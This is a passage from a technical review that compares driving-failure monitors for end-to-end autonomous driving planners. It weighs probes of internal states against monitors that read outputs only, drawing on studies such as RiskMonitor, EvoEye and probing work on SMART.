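| Average path error above 2 metres | 0.868 | 0.924 | 0.917 |
| Sideways error above 1 metre after 3 seconds | 0.875 | 0.909 | 0.903 |
| Heading error above 10° in the last second | 0.910 | 0.922 | 0.925 |
| Less than 1 metre from a road user | 0.705 | 0.703 | Not given |
| Contact with the edge of the road | 0.780 | 0.818 | 0.802 |

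The road-edge result is the best answer to the objection. Half of the 512 planning numbers relate the car to the map, which the other monitor did not have, yet they did not improve that monitor's predictions. This may be because most contacts happen in recognisable situations, such as tight turns at speed, which the car's motion and path already reveal.

The result for other road users is less conclusive. Two monitors with the same AUROC can catch different failures, and combining them would then help. Advani and colleagues claim in their introduction that combining them did not help, but they list no AUROC for the combination. Their outputs-only monitor also lacked some of VAD's outputs, including its predictions of where other road users will go, which a monitor could compare with the planned path.

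### Turns and straight roads

Advani and colleagues warn that the highest scores in the table, those for heading error, are misleading. VAD often got the heading wrong in turns but seldom on straight roads, so the driving command alone gave an AUROC of 0.795, even though it indicates only which way the car is meant to go.

For example, suppose 1% of 800 frames on straight roads fail, and 40% of 200 frames in turns fail. A monitor that gives every turn frame the same high score and every straight-road frame the same low score has an AUROC of 0.89, even though it cannot distinguish good plans from bad ones within the turns.

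On strongly curved paths, where most heading failures occurred, all of VAD's monitors performed close to chance. The problem was milder for sideways error, which exceeded one metre on 25% of nearly straight paths and 53% of strongly curved ones. For this error, the best AUROC fell from about 0.91 to about 0.70 on the curved paths. Mixing easy and hard conditions in the same way may have inflated other results in this field, including the plot of day and night images by Ranjbar and colleagues.

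### How far the audit reaches

The audit covers two networks, and its probes were deliberately small. VAD calculates its path from the 512 planning numbers, so those numbers must already contain most of the information a monitor could get from the path. If a probe predicts failure less well from the numbers than another monitor does from the path, the probe has probably missed some of the information they contain. A larger probe might extract more. Advani and colleagues also tried fitting a probe to the errors of the LaneSegNet outputs-only monitor, but this brought no clear improvement either.

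The dataset may also favour watching the outputs. VAD's test frames come from nuScenes, a set of recorded drives. Earlier researchers found that a planner using only the car's own motion could compete with camera-based planners on this dataset. The car's motion might be much less informative on drives with more surprises. Because the drives are recordings, none of these failures happened while VAD was controlling a car.

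### RiskMonitor's case for internal access

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which tests RiskMonitor on four planners, including VAD. These planners keep a list of numbers, called a token, for their own plan and for each road user they track, and they turn the tokens into a planned path and predicted movements. RiskMonitor-T is a supervised probe that reads only the tokens. RiskMonitor-G also reads outputs, mainly the distances between the car's planned positions and each road user's predicted positions.

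A frame counts as a collision if the planned path would bring the car within one metre of another road user's true position, which happened on 7% to 8% of the test frames. The main comparison is with a rule that needs no training and applies the same one-metre test to the positions the planner predicts instead of the true ones. The table gives AUROC followed by average precision, which is precision averaged over all levels of recall. Guessing would give an average precision of about 0.08.

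| Planner | Rule on outputs | Tokens only | Tokens and outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 0.79, 0.37 | 0.82, 0.36 | 0.90, 0.62 |
| VAD | 0.72, 0.38 | 0.85, 0.40 | 0.91, 0.51 |
| GenAD | 0.77, 0.44 | 0.87, 0.46 | 0.90, 0.56 |
| SparseDrive | 0.78, 0.48 | 0.88, 0.46 | 0.91, 0.55 |

The tokens and the rule did not differ significantly in average precision for any planner, but the tokens had a significantly better AUROC for every planner except UniAD. The results differ because the rule gives a score of zero to every frame on which the planner predicts no contact. The rule's alarms are often right, but it cannot rank the zero-score frames, which contain 39% to 55% of the collisions. The tokens still carry some information about those frames.

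Combining tokens and outputs gave the best results, which shows that outputs improve a monitor that already has internal states. Advani and colleagues asked the reverse, whether internal states improve a monitor that already has outputs. To show that the tokens add something, Xiong and colleagues would have needed to train a monitor on the same distances and predicted movements without the tokens. They compared RiskMonitor-G only with the untrained rule, other untrained calculations and monitors that read tokens, so its advantage over the rule could come from the tokens, the training, or both.

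RiskMonitor gives a reason to doubt one part of the audit. Its tokens-only version had an AUROC of 0.85 for VAD plans that came within a metre of a road user, while the probes by Advani and colleagues reached only about 0.70 on what seems to be the same task. The two studies drew the boxes around road users differently and labelled different shares of frames as failures (7.7% and 12.8%), so the figures are not strictly comparable. But the gap is large enough to suggest that the small probes missed useful information in VAD's internal states. The audit's outputs-only monitor was probably also too weak on this task, because it had no information about other road users.

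### Objects the planner did not detect

Internal states should have their clearest advantage over outputs when a planner fails to detect an object. The outputs then contain no box for the object, but earlier calculations may still contain some trace of it. Between 11% and 21% of the collisions in the RiskMonitor tests involved an undetected object.

Xiong and colleagues set each monitor's threshold so that 10% of the uneventful frames raised a false alarm. The tokens-only monitor caught 43% to 52% of the collisions with undetected objects for VAD, GenAD and SparseDrive, but only 12.5% for UniAD, close to the 10% that random alarms would have caught. UniAD passes only the objects it tracks to its later stages, so the tokens contain little information about an object it missed.

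For the other three planners, Xiong and colleagues conclude that the tokens carry information about undetected objects. That may be right, but the monitor could also have learned that certain plans are risky in heavy traffic, whether or not the planner detects every car. A monitor trained on outputs could learn the same thing. Comparing the two monitors on these collisions alone would be one of the best tests of whether internal access helps, and nobody seems to have done it.

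### Braking on RiskMonitor's alarms

Xiong and colleagues also connected the monitors to the brakes in NeuroNCAP, a simulator that creates dangerous encounters from real recordings. UniAD drove the car until the monitor's score reached its threshold, then the car braked to a stop. This test gives stronger evidence than a score on recorded frames because the alarm changes what happens next. The table gives the percentage of runs that ended in a collision.

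| Encounter | No monitor | Rule on outputs | Tokens only | Tokens and outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary object | 36.6 | 1.4 | 6.0 | 0.6 |
| Road user from the side | 70.0 | 16.8 | 30.0 | 14.8 |
| Head-on | 85.2 | 81.6 | 43.6 | 55.6 |
| Average | 63.9 | 33.3 | 26.5 | 23.7 |

The rule did better than the tokens in two of the three kinds of encounter. The tokens' lower average comes entirely from the head-on runs, where the other vehicle approaches fast and the rule barely helped. This could be a real benefit of internal access, because a rule that relies on UniAD's prediction of the oncoming vehicle's position will raise its alarm too late if that prediction is bad.

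The advantage could also come from braking more readily. Every run in the simulator was dangerous, so the test did not penalize stopping the car on an ordinary road. Xiong and colleagues chose each threshold to balance recall against false alarms and did not give the monitors equal false-alarm rates. A fairer comparison would first set all the monitors to stop the car equally often in normal traffic.

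Such a requirement would be hard to meet on their recorded data. At one false alarm every two minutes, the monitor that used both tokens and outputs warned of only 34% to 54% of collision episodes. An episode is a run of frames in which the plan comes too close to someone. A new one began every 26 to 45 seconds, so these planners were far from ready to drive unsupervised. The test recordings total 50 minutes, which is too short to measure a rate of one false alarm an hour.

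### When the colliding vehicle appears in the internal state

Internal states might also explain a failure. In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) looked for predictions of other vehicles' movements inside three driving models. One had learned by imitating recorded drivers and another by trial and error in simulation. The third, SMART, predicts the movements of several vehicles at once.

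The researchers divided the area around the car into 64 squares, each 12.5 metres wide, and trained linear probes to read from the internal state which square a nearby vehicle would occupy one to four seconds later. The probes generally did better than ones trained on the model's raw inputs, so the networks had computed something useful about the future. Before collisions, however, the probes' signal for the vehicle about to be hit was weak and spread out at four, three and two seconds, and became strong only in the last second. This was true of both the imitation model and the one trained by trial and error, though the evidence for the second comes from far fewer collisions.

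This is discouraging for the idea of monitoring rare states. If the dangerous vehicle hardly registers until the last second, the internal state before then may look much like that of an ordinary drive. Jeon and colleagues did not measure novelty, so this is only an inference.

They then changed the internal predictions to see whether the plan would respond. If g is the list of activations for one nearby vehicle, the changed list is

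g′ = g + (α / |S|) Σₛ wₛ

Here wₛ is the probe's direction for a chosen position at future time s, S is the set of future times, and α sets the strength of the change. Jeon and colleagues moved the other vehicle's predicted position into the car's path in most cases and corrected a wrong prediction in the rest. The car's plan changed in 36 of 59 cases for the imitation model, 37 of 58 for the model trained by trial and error, and 40 of 64 for SMART.

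This experiment is better evidence than a correlation that internal predictions influence plans. But a probe also decoded the "plan", from a later layer, and the experiment did not test whether the car would have driven differently. Jeon and colleagues did not build a failure monitor or compare anything with the models' outputs, so their results cannot show that internal access improves a warning. The results do suggest that a monitor could look for a mismatch between the internal prediction for a vehicle and where that vehicle goes.

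### Messages between modules in EvoEye

*EvoEye* (Cheng, Briand and Xie, 2026) describes a monitor that uses internal signals from Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system. Here, "internal" refers to the messages that Apollo's separate perception, prediction, planning and control modules send each other. These include detected obstacles, predicted movements, the planned path, and steering and braking commands. Each message is a module's output, and the monitor reads no activations.

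EvoEye learns from simulated drives to predict a collision within three seconds. The paper tests it on vehicles cutting in on a highway and on an intersection without protected turns. It also presents a novelty score like SelfOracle's, but trained on messages from collision-free driving instead of camera images.

| Monitor | AUROC, highway | AUROC, intersection |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty score on all messages | 0.579 | 0.714 |
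| Time to collision | 0.558 | 0.857 |
| EvoEye, perception messages only | 0.719 | 0.905 |
| EvoEye, all messages | 0.774 | 0.918 |

Given the same messages, the monitor trained on collisions did far better than the novelty score. At the intersection, even time to collision, a simple calculation from distances and speeds, beat the novelty score. These results match those for LaneSegNet and for the trajectory predictor by Wiederer and colleagues, although the rare states here are combinations of outputs instead of activations.

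EvoEye then ran new simulations similar to the ones it had performed poorly on and retrained on the results. After six hours of this, its AUROC rose to 0.800 on the highway and 0.943 at the intersection.

Its false alarms are a more serious problem than the AUROC suggests. Before the extra training, at a threshold meant to give false alarms on 5% of safe frames, it raised an alarm in all 25 highway drives that ended in a collision. Given the published precision of 37.3%, it must also have raised one in 42 of the 50 drives that did not. The median warning came 4.2 seconds before impact, outside the three-second window that EvoEye had learned to predict, so some of these early warnings may have been false alarms that happened to come before a collision.

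Adding messages from more modules improved the results, which supports combining several kinds of output. Cheng, Briand and Xie did not try adding activations, so it is unknown whether those would have improved the results further.

### Vision-language-action models

Some newer driving systems use vision-language-action models, which take camera images and written instructions and output movements. No published study seems to have tested whether adding internal states improves an outputs-only failure monitor for such a model in a car. The closest work is on robots. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) starts from the hypothesis that a robot model's internal representations of its actions contain signs of failure that the actions and camera images do not show. Testing this hypothesis requires the kind of comparison Advani and colleagues made, with a strong monitor of the actions and images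 as the baseline.

That baseline could also be stronger than theirs, which used the outputs from a single moment. *Progress Probes P²* (2026), another study of robot models, defines a monitor as a function of everything the robot has observed and done so far. Even a short history can help. EvoEye's AUROC rose from 0.725 to 0.774 on the highway and from 0.899 to 0.918 at the intersection when it used five consecutive sets of messages, covering about a quarter of a second, instead of one. A planner that keeps changing its path from one frame to the next may be about to fail, and a monitor can detect those changes from the outputs alone.
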